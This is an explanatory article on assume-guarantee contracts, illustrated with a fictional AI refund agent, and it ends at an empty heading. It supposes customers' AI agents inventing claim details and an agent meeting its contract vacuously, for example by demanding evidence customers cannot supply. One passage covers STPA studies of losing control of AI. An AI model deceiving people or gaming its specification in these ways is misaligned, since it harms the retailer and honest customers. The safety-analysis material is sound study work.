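# Assume-guarantee contracts whose environment assumptions cannot be validated

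## What an assume-guarantee contract promises

An assume-guarantee contract is a specification for one part of a larger system. It states what the part will do as long as its surroundings meet a given condition. For example, the supplier of a pump controller may promise that a tank will never overflow as long as water enters it no faster than a stated rate. Engineers use such contracts mainly for cars, aircraft and other machines that several companies build together. A supplier with a contract knows what to build without seeing the rest of the design, and the company that assembles the parts can check on paper whether they will work together.

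Promises about interacting systems almost have to take this conditional form. Abadi and Lamport's *Composing Specifications* (1993) gives two examples. A Pascal program may go wrong if the input system gives it a value of the wrong type, and a circuit may go wrong if an input line carries a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. In both cases an engineer can establish that the input will be valid by analysing the input system or the circuit that drives the line. When the environment includes people, institutions and other AI systems, nobody can prove in advance how they will behave, but the guarantee still depends on their behaviour.

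### Origins

The conditional promise goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper on proving programs correct, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, in which P{Q}R means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Under a rule in the same paper, if the result of one program is the precondition of the next, running the two in sequence delivers the second result whenever the first precondition holds. For programs that run at the same time, a precondition is not enough, because the surroundings keep acting while the program runs. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions analogous to preconditions and results. Cliff Jones did the same kind of work for programs that share memory, using a "rely" condition to limit what other programs may do to the shared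 variables during an operation and a "guarantee" condition to limit what the operation may do to them. Bauer, David and colleagues (2012), in *Moving from Specifications to Contracts in Component-based Design*, credit these proof methods with inspiring the separation of assumptions from guarantees in later contract theories.

Bertrand Meyer brought the idea into everyday programming as "design by contract" in the language Eiffel. The caller of a routine must meet its precondition and the routine must then deliver its result, so a programmer whose precondition excludes negative arguments need not write code to handle them. The language's documentation, Eiffel's *ET*, adds that a contract should be "satisfiable by an honest partner". Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, who worked on a European project about design across chains of suppliers, set out the general theory in *A Generic Model of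 Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007). They took the notion of a contract from Meyer but let assumptions and guarantees describe whole histories of a system, so that the same operations apply to function, timing and safety. In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues widened this into a theory that covers most competing theories. They also gave a practical reason for writing assumptions down: incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use repeatedly cause failures that send manufacturers and suppliers back to redesign.

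### The terms, and a refund agent

A fictional retailer, whose figures here are all illustrative, lets an AI agent decide refund claims. The agent receives 10,000 claims a day, checks each one, and pays or refuses it.

The refund agent is the component, the part of the system that the contract binds. Its environment is everything outside it that affects it: the customers, the AI agents that some customers use to file claims, the employee who must approve large refunds, and the policy service, a program that supplies the retailer's current refund limits. A trace is a record of what the component and its environment did over time. One day's trace contains the claims, the limits that the policy service returned, the approver's decisions and the payments. It also contains facts that might not appear in any log, such as whether a claim was true.

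A guarantee is what the component promises, and the retailer wants two of them:

- G1: at most 50 false claims are paid in a day.
- G2: no unjustified refund above 200 euros is paid.

An assumption is a condition on the environment under which the component makes its promise. The retailer's engineers write down four:

- A1: at most 2% of the day's claims are false.
- A2: the policy service returns the limits in force.
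- A3: the human approver refuses unjustified large refunds.
- A4: customers' AI agents report purchases truthfully, including the state in which the goods arrived.

The contract is the pair (A, G), with all four assumptions on one side and both guarantees on the other.

At most 2% of the 10,000 claims are false, which is 200 claims. The agent's check lets through at most 20% of those, so the agent pays at most 40 false claims, ten fewer than the limit in G1. Both percentages are daily maximums; if they were averages, some days would exceed them. The truthfulness of customers' AI agents matters because the 20% comes from tests on claims that people wrote themselves, and an AI agent that invents convincing details might pass the check more often. For G2, the agent sends every claim above the 200-euro limit to the approver. This works only if the policy service has returned the right limit and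 the approver refuses the claims it should.

### Meeting a contract, and meeting it vacuously

Let A stand for the set of all traces on which the assumption holds, G for the set on which the guarantee holds, and M for the set of traces that the component can produce. The component meets the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, if every trace it can produce on which the assumption holds is also one on which the guarantee holds. Benveniste and colleagues give an equivalent form, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of traces on which the assumption fails. Every trace of the component must lie within G or outside A. Only one kind of trace can break the contract: one on which the environment did its part and the component failed to do its own.

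Four possible days for the refund agent illustrate this. For simplicity, let A1 be the only assumption in doubt and G1 the only guarantee.

| False claims received | False claims paid | Assumption true (at most 2%)? | Guarantee true (at most 50)? | Contract met that day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | yes | yes | yes |
| 200 | 60 | yes | no | no |
| 220 | 44 | no | yes | yes |
| 400 | 80 | no | no | yes |

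This is the truth table of "if A then G". Wherever the assumption is false, the last column is "yes", however many false claims the agent paid. On the day with 400 false claims, the agent could have paid all 400 without breaking the contract. This is called vacuous satisfaction, which means meeting a contract only because the assumption was false.

An agent that pays every claim does not meet the contract, because on a day when exactly 2% of claims were false it would pay all 200 false ones, and that trace satisfies A but violates G. But an agent that checks carefully until the 201st false claim and pays everything from then on does meet it. If no trace satisfies the assumption, every component meets the contract. An author can therefore make any product compliant by adding assumptions, and each addition makes the contract easier to meet and less useful to the person relying on it.

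This logic is reasonable between a car maker and a supplier. A brake supplier should not be responsible for a car that is heavier than the specification allowed, and the car maker, who controls the weight, can be held to it. The refund agent has no counterpart like the car maker, so when the share of false claims doubles, the agent is not at fault under the contract and the retailer has no other signatory to hold responsible for the 80 payments.

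*The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes two attempts to tighten the definition. Mangeruca and colleagues use explicit preconditions to rule out components that meet their contracts vacuously. Damm and colleagues distinguish between weak assumptions, which only define where the guarantee applies, and strong assumptions, which forbid engineers to install the component in an environment that violates them. Treating A1 as strong would forbid the retailer to run the agent when more than 2% of claims are false. That is a sensible rule, but the retailer would have to know the percentage to follow it.

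### Fitting contracts together

Before anyone builds the component, two checks can show that a contract is badly written. In the terms of Benveniste and colleagues, a contract is consistent if some component can meet it and compatible if some environment can satisfy its assumption. Both checks turn on who controls what. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, put it as a rule that components cannot constrain their environment. A guarantee that fewer than 50 customers a day will submit false claims would make the refund agent's contract inconsistent, since customers decide what they submit. The opposite mistake is to assume something that lies in the component's own hands. Suppose the contract assumed that the approver receives at most 30 cases a day but left the agent free to send 300. No environment could keep that assumption true, and the contract would be incompatible.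 (An agent that merely influences its environment, say by attracting fraud through leniency, poses a subtler problem.)

Two sound contracts can also conflict when they bind the same component. For example, the finance department may require approval for every refund above 200 euros, while customer service may require every justified refund to be paid within an hour. If approval takes a day, no agent can meet both requirements for a justified refund above 200 euros.

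Refinement is the relation that allows one component to replace another. A contract refines a second contract if it accepts every environment that the second accepts and allows only components that would also meet the second. In practice, the refining contract assumes less and promises more. Suppose a new version of the refund agent lets through at most 15% of false claims. Its contract could tolerate 3% false claims and still promise at most 45 false payments, because 3% of 10,000 claims is 300 and 15% of 300 is 45. The retailer could install the new version wherever the old one ran. For people who cannot verify their assumptions, assuming less is often more valuable than promising more, because an assumption of 3% is safer to rely on than one of 2%, regardless of what the contract promises.

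To compare contracts in this way mathematicians first rewrite each guarantee as G ∪ ¬A, the largest set of traces that the contract permits. The rewriting changes nothing about which components meet the contract. It also gives a compact formula for composition, the operation that yields one contract for two components working together. For contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′) in this form, the composite guarantee is G ∩ G′ and the composite assumption is

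(A ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(G ∩ G′).

The composite contract guarantees what both components guarantee. Its assumption need not require the outside world to satisfy both A and A′, because each component is part of the other's environment and can guarantee some of what the other assumes. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) derives the formula for the composite from three requirements. Any two components that meet their own contracts must together meet the composite one. The first component, placed in any environment that the composite contract allows, must give the second an environment that satisfies A′, and the second must likewise give the first one that satisfies A. The composite is the most demanding contract, in the order of refinement, that satisfies all three.

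As an example of the formula, suppose the policy service has its own contract, which assumes that finance staff enter every change of limit before it takes effect and guarantees that the service returns the limits in force. This guarantee is word for word the refund agent's assumption A2, so when the two programs run together, A2 is no longer an assumption about the outside world. Proving an assumption this way, usually from another component's contract, is called discharging it.

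The combined system now depends instead on the finance staff entering changes on time. Discharging an assumption moves the dependence outward, in this case from the refund agent to the policy service and then to the finance staff. If another program with a contract entered the changes, the dependence would move again. The chain stops at the first person, institution, or AI system for which no one can supply a proof.

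Contracts need particular care when each assumes what the other promises. Suppose the refund agent promises to accept a report from a customer's agent without further documents, provided that the report is truthful, and the customer's agent promises truthful reports, provided that the refund agent demands no documents. Each contract appears to discharge the other's assumption. But if the refund agent demands documents and the customer's agent lies, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false. Under the composition formula, the intersection of the two rewritten guarantees contains the traces on which both promises hold and also those on which both fail. Circular reasoning of this kind was, according to Benveniste and colleagues, the main issue in the research of the early 1990s, and Abadi and Lamport's principal result was a set of rules for when a combination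 of components has the property its designers want.

### From the model to the world

The algebra works on sets of traces that an engineer has written down, so a proof about those sets is a proof about a model and may not hold for the physical system. Hoare recognized this limit in 1969. He wrote that once the program, its compiler and the circuit design had been proved correct, one could predict results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

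Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the step across this gap as a rule. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, machines under software control, and the rule accompanies a survey of 423 assumptions from 104 research papers. It involves four things: the real system w, the conditions e that it meets in operation, the model m, and the material x that engineers used at design time, such as test data. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model and the design material. An operational guarantee G is a property of the real system in its real conditions, which observation could in principle refute. An assumption A is a statement about all four together, and it must be possible both for it to be true and for evidence to refute it. The rule is then

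(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) together imply (w, e ⊨ G),

where ⊨ means "satisfies". A guarantee proved of the model, together with true assumptions, yields a guarantee about the world.

For the refund agent, the abstract guarantee is the calculation that ends in 40 false payments. That calculation is correct and will remain so. The operational guarantee is that the retailer pays no more than 50 false claims on a given Tuesday. Only the assumptions connect the two. If an assumption is false, the operational guarantee may still hold, as it did on the day with 220 false claims, but the calculation is no longer a reason to believe it.

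The rule also shows that the retailer's list is incomplete. In Li and colleagues' sense, assumptions cover how well the model fits the component as well as how the environment behaves. The 20% figure came from a set of old claims, which is part of the design material x. It applies on Tuesday only if Tuesday's false claims are about as easy to detect as the old ones were. None of the four assumptions states this condition in full. A4 excludes one way the condition could fail, but it could also fail if human customers adopted a new style of fraud.

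Contract theory offers little guidance on how to establish the assumptions in this rule. Li and colleagues observe that assume-guarantee frameworks treat assumptions as statements to be proved formally, while the world they refer to is informal. An assumption that cannot be proved may still be validated or monitored. Validating it means gathering evidence that it holds in the real environment, for instance by having investigators examine a random sample of last month's claims and count the false ones. Such evidence can be strong, but it concerns last month. Monitoring it means having a program check for violations while the system runs, which requires something the program can observe. A monitor can compare the limits from the policy service with the finance department's published table every minute, but it cannot measure the share of false claims, because nothing in a claim shows that it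 is false.

An assumption that nobody has discharged and no monitor covers can fail silently, meaning that it becomes false without anyone or anything in the system noticing. Suppose the share of false claims rises from 2% to 4% and the agent's check performs at its limit. The agent now refuses 320 false claims instead of 160, and pays 80 instead of 40. Nobody notices the 80, because the agent took each of them for a true claim. An attentive manager might ask about the extra refusals. The approver's failure could leave even less evidence. If a tired approver accepts every large refund one day, the log contains a series of approved refunds, just as it would if every large claim had been sound. An auditor who compares the agent's conduct with its contract will find nothing wrong in either case, because the agent meets the contract in both, though with the tired approver it does so only vacuously,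 since the assumption is false.

### What the retailer could prove

Of the four assumptions, A2 is the best candidate for proof. The retailer owns the policy service's code, and its engineers could prove that the service returns whatever limits it holds. They would still have to assume that the finance staff are punctual and the machines are reliable.

A1 is about what thousands of strangers will choose to do. The terms of sale forbid each of them to lie, but anyone who makes a false claim is already breaking them, and no agreement binds customers as a group to stay under 2%. The retailer can estimate the rate by sampling.

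The approver in A3 is an employee with a duty to refuse unjustified refunds. That duty makes refusal more likely and gives the retailer grounds for complaint afterwards, but it doesn't prove what the approver will decide next. The retailer could validate the assumption by slipping invented claims into the approver's queue and counting how many get through.

A4 is about software, as A2 is, but other companies run the customers' AI agents, on instructions that the retailer cannot read, for users who gain from a successful claim. Even a company that can inspect its own language model cannot currently prove that the model will be truthful in every conversation. G1 therefore depends on two assumptions that nobody can prove, and G2 needs an approver whom nobody can prove reliable, however good the proof of the policy service is.

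## Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

The refund agent's contract depends on a condition that its authors never stated. Their calculation took it for granted that 10,000 claims arrive each day, but on the first day after a holiday the retailer might receive 15,000. If 2% of those are false, the agent receives 300 false claims and may pay 20% of them, or 60. A1 is true that day, because it limits only the share of false claims, and G1 is false. The engineers need a fifth assumption:

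- A5: at most 12,500 claims arrive in a day.

At that number the agent pays at most 50 false claims, exactly the limit in G1.

The calculation did not reveal the missing assumption because the engineers had put 10,000 into their model as a constant, which ruled out busier days. If they had used a variable, they would have had to limit it to finish the proof, and they would have discovered A5. In general, a proof exposes a missing assumption only where the model allows that assumption to be false. *Igloo* (2020), a paper on verifying programs that run across several computers, likewise acknowledges that its results hold only if the modelled environment includes everything the real one can do. Engineers can discharge some parts of that assumption, for instance by verifying the operating system too. Other parts, such as the description of what an attacker can do, "cannot be eliminated through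 formal proofs".

### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for where such assumptions fail in practice. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. The prototypes' developers had written machine-checked proofs that the core programs meet their specifications. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a test program duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail.

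The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. None was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although protocol bugs are common in comparable unverified systems. Three were in the verification tools, two were in the specifications, and the other 11 were in the shim layer, a thin piece of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. In all 11 cases, the proved program relied on behavior that the shim layer did not provide. Verdi's server, for example, assumed that a single network read returns a complete request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data.

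One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose code prevents the server from executing the same request twice although its specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider the property one of the system's guarantees, but a user could easily have assumed that it was.

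The study turned this trick into a method called negative testing, in which engineers break a program on purpose and check whether it then fails verification. The method also works on contracts. An agent that pays out twice on every justified claim under 200 euros satisfies both G1 and G2, and so does an agent that refuses every claim. The retailer wants neither agent, so its contract is missing guarantees as well as assumptions.

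Sixteen bugs in three prototypes from the 2010s don't establish a general rate, and the researchers did not look for faults in the operating systems or the hardware. Still, the proofs worked for the parts they covered, and the bugs were at the boundaries of those parts. The environment there consisted mostly of networks and disks, whose behaviour engineers can look up, but there is no such documentation for the refund agent's customers.

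### What researchers write down

The survey by Li and colleagues partly shows how often engineers state their assumptions about people. The 104 papers in their survey were published between 2014 and 2024 and cover software-controlled machines. Li and colleagues searched them for guarantees and the assumptions attached to them, which are often introduced with words like "assume", "given" or "provided that". They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, assigning 637 in all, and grouped the 14 labels into four categories.

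Modelling assumptions, such as that a simplified equation describes a vehicle well enough, account for 53.8% of the labels. External constraints account for 19.0%, physical conditions for 18.7%, and sensing and perception for 8.5%. Within external constraints, tools such as simulators make up 10.0% of all labels, and the surroundings, including other agents, make up 7.1%. The remaining 1.9%, about a dozen labels, covers human behaviour and faults and tampering together.

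That number should be read with caution, because the survey left out research on how people interact with these machines, where assumptions about human behaviour would be most common. The researchers labelled by hand, and they warn that their broadest label, for the choice of a mathematical model, may have absorbed assumptions that belonged elsewhere. They also discarded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could refute them, and authors may well fall back on such phrases when the environment contains people. Authors short of space may also leave out conditions they know. Still, the survey does show that an engineer who learns to write guarantees from this literature will see very few stated assumptions about people.

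### Working through STPA

Safety engineers have developed several methods for finding unstated assumptions before an accident reveals them. Of these, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses most on people. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that a system can cause harm while every part of it works as specified. In one example, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion of the boats triggered the device, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that any car moving with its engine off was being stolen.

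STPA begins with losses, meaning anything that the people concerned would find unacceptable. The retailer could lose money to unjustified refunds, and an honest customer could go without a refund. The analysts then list hazards, states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions outside are at their worst. A hazard has to be something the designers can control, so "many customers lie" does not qualify. These do:

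- H1: the retailer pays more than 50 false claims in a day.
- H2: the retailer pays an unjustified refund above 200 euros.
- H3: the retailer leaves a justified claim unpaid.

The analysts turn each hazard into a requirement by reversing it. H1 and H2 become the guarantees G1 and G2. H3 becomes a requirement that the contract lacks, which is why an agent that refuses everyone could satisfy the contract.

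Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around everything its designers have some control over. The approver works for the retailer, so the approver belongs inside that boundary, although the contract places the approver in the agent's environment. This difference makes STPA useful to contract writers, because analysts examine the same people whose behaviour the contract takes for granted.

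Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who decides what and on what information. For the refund agent a table is enough:

| Who decides | Decisions | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Finance department | set a refund limit | monthly totals |
| Refund agent | pay, refuse, or send to the approver | the claim and the current limit |
| Approver | approve or refuse | the claim as the approver's screen displays it |

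The handbook calls the decisions "control actions" and the returning information "feedback". An arrow in the diagram, or a row in this table, means only that someone can give an instruction. The later steps cover whether anyone will follow it.

The analysts then ask how each decision could produce a hazard. There are four possibilities: someone fails to make the decision, makes it when it is wrong, makes it too early or too late, or keeps it in force for too short or too long a time. For example, the approver may leave a justified claim undecided, which is H3, or approve a refund of 600 euros for a phone that arrived intact, which is H2. A refusal comes too late if the agent has already sent the money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a request for approval that follows an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Duration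 does not apply to an approval, because it is a single act.

Finally, the analysts look for the causal scenarios, the reasons someone might make the wrong decision. For the 600-euro phone, the approver might be ill, follow a bad procedure, obey a wrong instruction or hold a false belief. According to the handbook, a false belief may arise because the information is wrong, the person misreads it, it comes late, or the system never supplied it.

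That last possibility leads to something new. Suppose the customer has reported five broken phones in six months. Each report is believable by itself. The approver's screen displays only the current claim, so the approver takes it for the customer's first and approves it. The contract therefore depends on a sixth assumption:

- A6: the approver can see the customer's earlier claims when deciding.

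One could object that A3 covers this already, since it requires the approver to refuse unjustified large refunds. Logically it does, and on the day of the fifth phone A3 is false. But A3 gives no hint of the cause, and a retailer that saw only A3 fail might send the approver on a training course. With A6 on the list, its engineers can look at the screen and change it. STPA has split an assumption about a person's judgment into a part about judgment and a part about software that the retailer owns. (If the refund agent itself prepared the case for the approver, showing the earlier claims would be the agent's own task and would belong among its guarantees.)

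The same problem arises outside refunds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that what the overseers of an AI agent see depends on where they stand in the process, so someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps. An assumption about oversight is incomplete if it omits what the overseer sees. The best-known assumption about what overseers will do is in Boeing's hazard assessment for the 737 MAX, which relied on pilots reacting within seconds.

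Such assumptions can also be false for a long time before an accident happens. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. According to Leveson and Thomas, the design of air traffic control assumed that two controllers would be on duty, and that airlines trained pilots to obey the automatic collision warning if it contradicted the controller. The control centre had been working with fewer controllers at night for some time, and the airline had not been giving that training. Apparently either nobody was responsible for checking these assumptions, or whoever was responsible was not checking them.

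### Guidewords, failure modes and plans

STPA is a roundabout way to find A5, which a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study would find in minutes. Chemical engineers devised HAZOP for process plants. A team applies a short list of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "late" and "other than", to each flow and quantity in a design. Applying "more" to the number of claims per day gives A5. Applying "late" to the refund limits leads the team to consider finance staff entering a change an hour after it takes effect. "Other than" leads them to consider a claim from someone other than the buyer. A careful team might reach A6 by asking what happens when the approver sees only part of a customer's history, but only if someone had listed that history as a flow. The method suits a design that already exists on paper and has numbers in it.

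Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. A review of hazard analysis for nuclear plants by VTT, a Finnish research institute, classes it with HAZOP among the traditional methods. An FMEA of the policy service would list a missing limit, an outdated limit and a limit in the wrong currency, all of which bear on A2. It would probably miss A6, because the approver's screen displays what its designers intended. Similarly, a presentation from INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, assigns FMEA to parts that are unreliable but not dangerous, and STPA to systems that are dangerous although nothing in them is unreliable. It lists both HAZOP and STPA for cases that are unreliable and dangerous.

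Unlike these methods, the one in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) checks whether the plan itself still fits the world. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it at the research institute RAND when the end of the Cold War had upset the US Army's long-range plans. Planners start from a written plan and look for the beliefs about the future that make it sensible. An assumption counts as important if the organization would have to change its plans significantly were it false. Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" in a 2002 book of the same title.

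The 1993 report is most useful for finding assumptions that nobody has stated. It advises planners to look for choices and ask what the world would have to be like for each choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" reveals more than "We will produce the highest quality soldiers," since no army would plan the opposite of the latter. Planners who applied the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Of the examples in the report, Dewar and colleagues thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. One was that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective. The planners had to argue that the doctrine assumed this, based on where it relied on those weapons and its lack of any plan in case they did not work.

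The retailer made a choice of this kind when it decided that only refunds above 200 euros need a person's approval. That makes sense if large frauds arrive as large claims. But a customer can avoid the approval step by splitting a false claim for 600 euros into four claims of 150 euros. G2 remains true because no refund is above 200 euros, yet the retailer still loses 600 euros. Assumption-based planning is the better choice for beliefs of this sort, and for contracts meant to last for years, because it also involves identifying which assumptions could plausibly fail within a set period. It is less useful for a single screen or decision.

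### Comparisons and recent uses

There is little good evidence on which method finds more. Leveson, who developed STPA, and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), written by STPA users who think highly of the method, instead describes it as labour-intensive and says its cost limits its use. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways a system's functions can fail, and preferred STPA for systems made of several interacting, software-heavy parts.

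In a small controlled experiment, 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The methods differed significantly in effectiveness and efficiency, but not in how easy they were to understand and use. Results from 21 students don't establish which method an experienced team should prefer. None of the three systems faced users who profit from deceiving it, as the refund agent does. For the retailer, it makes sense to run a HAZOP meeting on the quantities first, because it takes less effort than STPA, and to use STPA for the decisions that people make.

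*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and cites a 2025 analysis by Mylius as one of the early applications of STPA to advanced AI. One resulting requirement is that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities of the model in use. Another is that the system must detect when the model has outgrown its safeguards and either strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. Both requirements concern an assumption that a developer could easily leave unstated, namely that the model is no more capable than the one for which engineers designed the safeguards.

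Language models can also do some of the work of a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that does this and applies STPA to the tool itself, treating the language model, the program that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis found hazards that an engineer studying a braking system would have no reason to consider. The tool might fail to log a call to the model or email a report with validation errors unresolved, or someone might tamper with the system description to steer the results. If the retailer asks a language model to search for missing assumptions, trusting the resulting list will mean assuming that nothing like this has happened.

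### When to stop

No method can show that a list of assumptions is complete, and Dewar and colleagues acknowledge this about their own. They recommend repeating the exercise in every planning cycle and adding to the old list each time. They consider missing an assumption less harmful than neglecting the most important ones already found. A list can also be too long to use, and they say 2,000 assumptions is clearly too many. But they advise planners to err towards inclusion. They also want an organization's leaders to take part in any decision to shorten the list, because each deletion removes an option the leaders might have wanted.

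STPA can offer a limited kind of completeness. Leveson and Thomas state that their four types of unsafe decision are provably the only ones. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for the causal scenarios as well, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The table for the refund agent contains six decisions, so checking each for the four types takes 24 questions. A team can prove that it has answered all 24, but not that the table has the right rows. This table omits the customer's bank, which can reverse the original card payment after the agent has paid a refund, so that the customer gets the money back twice.

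Engineers can roughly estimate how many assumptions are missing with a calculation that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the engineers find 12 assumptions and the retailer's fraud investigators, working separately, find 10, with 8 on both lists. The investigators have found 8 of the engineers' 12, or two thirds. If their 10 are also two thirds of all the assumptions, the total is 15. The two groups together have found 14, so about one is missing. The estimate works only if the groups overlook different things. Two teams of engineers from the same office would probably overlook the same things, produce nearly identical lists and conclude that almost nothing was left to find. It is better to get the second list from an approver, or from someone who has made a living from false refund claims.

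The retailer can reasonably stop searching when a new group with different experience finds no further assumption whose failure would change the contract. It can then enter the assumptions in a register, with a test and an owner for each, and deploy the agent. The list should stay open after deployment. Leveson and Thomas want any hazard that occurs to trigger a review of the whole safety process, even if no loss results. If the retailer pays 900 euros for a phone that was never broken, its engineers should go back to the list even if the customer returns the money.

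## Stating an assumption so that it can be tested

Suppose the retailer's engineers replaced their whole list of assumptions with the sentence "The environment behaves reasonably." Hardly anyone in the company would disagree with it. But suppose that one day 400 of the 10,000 claims are false and the agent pays 80 of them. The engineers can argue that customers behaved unreasonably, so the agent kept its contract. The finance department can answer that every retailer has days like that. Counting the false claims can't settle the argument, because the sentence contains no number to compare the count with. An assumption should divide the possible traces into those on which the guarantee applies and those on which it does not. This one lets people choose afterwards which traces to exclude.

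### Four tests

An assumption is usable if some observation would show it to be false, some environment can satisfy it whatever the component does, it has a scope and a time limit, and the guarantee depends on it.

An assumption can be testable even if the observation that would refute it is expensive. A1 is testable because investigators could examine every claim from one Tuesday and find 201 false ones. "The approver eventually decides every case" is not testable, because an approver who has ignored a case for a year might still decide it tomorrow. "The approver decides every case within two working days" is testable, because a case still undecided after two working days would show it to be false.

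A1 does not specify which days it covers. If the engineers took the 2% from last spring's claims, they should write that at most 2% of the claims decided on any day from April to June are false. In July someone has to renew or withdraw the assumption.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, require that the component cannot make the assumption false by its own actions, since it could then meet its contract vacuously. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, give an example with two robots in a small grid. The contract for the first robot's controller assumed that the second robot would eventually move if the two stood side by side and the first stayed put. From some positions the first robot could trap the second, which made the assumption false and released the controller from its task. Ehlers and Raman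 find such positions by adding an impossible guarantee to the contract. If the component can still fulfil the contract from a given position, it must be doing so by breaking an assumption. A refund agent whose contract assumed that customers supply any evidence it requests could do the same by asking for photographs of packaging they threw away weeks ago.

Engineers can check whether a guarantee depends on an assumption by deleting the assumption and seeing whether the guarantee is still achievable. In another of Ehlers and Raman's examples, a robot travels between two corners of a building with two doors, and the contract assumes that each door keeps reopening. The robot could do its job without either assumption. The assumption about the bottom door helped it towards both corners, but the one about the top door was no use to any controller that their software would build. The engineer can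 delete that assumption, unless someone forgot to specify a task that needs the top door. Ehlers and Raman also count how many violations a component can tolerate. A delivery robot that should have tolerated one violation tolerated five, because a guarantee missing from its contract let it avoid all work by never declaring itself ready.

The refund agent's A6, that the approver can see the customer's earlier claims, fails this test, because A3 logically covers it. The remedy is to narrow A3: *when the customer's earlier claims are on the screen*, the approver refuses every unjustified refund above 200 euros. G2 now needs both. G1 also depends on the 20% limit from the tests on human-written claims, which still needs an entry:

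- A7: the check lets through at most 20% of the false claims that people write themselves.

Under A4, customers' AI agents file no false claims, so people write every false claim. Together with A1 and A5, this means the agent pays at most 50 false claims. The calculation fails if any of the four assumptions is missing.

### The weakest assumption

Many assumptions can support the same guarantee. The weakest is the least restrictive one that is still sufficient. *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, by Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, describes it as restricting the environment "no more and no less than is necessary". If the component and its environment have a finite number of states, a program can compute the weakest assumption by working backwards from violations of the guarantee.

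The retailer's analysts overlooked the customer's bank, which can serve as a small example. Suppose we add a guarantee, G3, that no customer gets the money back twice for the same purchase. Once the agent approves a refund, the money leaves overnight and nobody can stop it.

| State | Who acts | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim open | agent | approves the refund | refund approved |
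| claim open | bank | reverses the card payment | claim closed |
| refund approved | agent | sends the money | customer refunded |
| refund approved | bank | reverses the card payment | approved and reversed |
| approved and reversed | agent | sends the money | **error** |
| customer refunded | bank | reverses the card payment | **error** |

Two actions lead to the error. The bank's reversal after the customer has the refund is an environment move, so the assumption must forbid it. The other is the agent's own overnight payment, which no assumption about the bank can forbid. The state "approved and reversed" is therefore as bad as the error itself, and the assumption must forbid the bank's move into that state as well. The only bank move left is a reversal while the claim is still open, which is harmless because the agent then closes the claim. The result is:

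- A8: the bank does not reverse a card payment after the agent has approved a refund for it.

An author guessing at the assumption might have written that the bank never reverses a payment. This would be enough for G3, but one harmless reversal would make it false. Another guess might have been that the bank does not reverse a payment once the customer *has* the refund, which overlooks a reversal during the night before the refund arrives.

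Blundell and colleagues use computed assumptions to test programs separately. They run one program under the assumption and check that the other satisfies it. They applied this to the control software of K9, an experimental NASA rover, and found that one component departed from its design. The departure did not violate the property they were checking, so verifying the whole system against that property would not have revealed it. (A monitor can also check a computed assumption during operation.)

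A weaker assumption is safer to rely on because it holds on every trace where a stronger one does, and possibly on more, but it can be hard to read. The weakest assumption A for which M ∩ A ⊆ G is G ∪ ¬M, which contains all traces on which the guarantee holds and all traces the component cannot produce. This means that the environment must do nothing that would make the component fail, which is correct, but nobody could use it to check a bank. A8 is readable only because the example has so few states.

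### When no component exists yet

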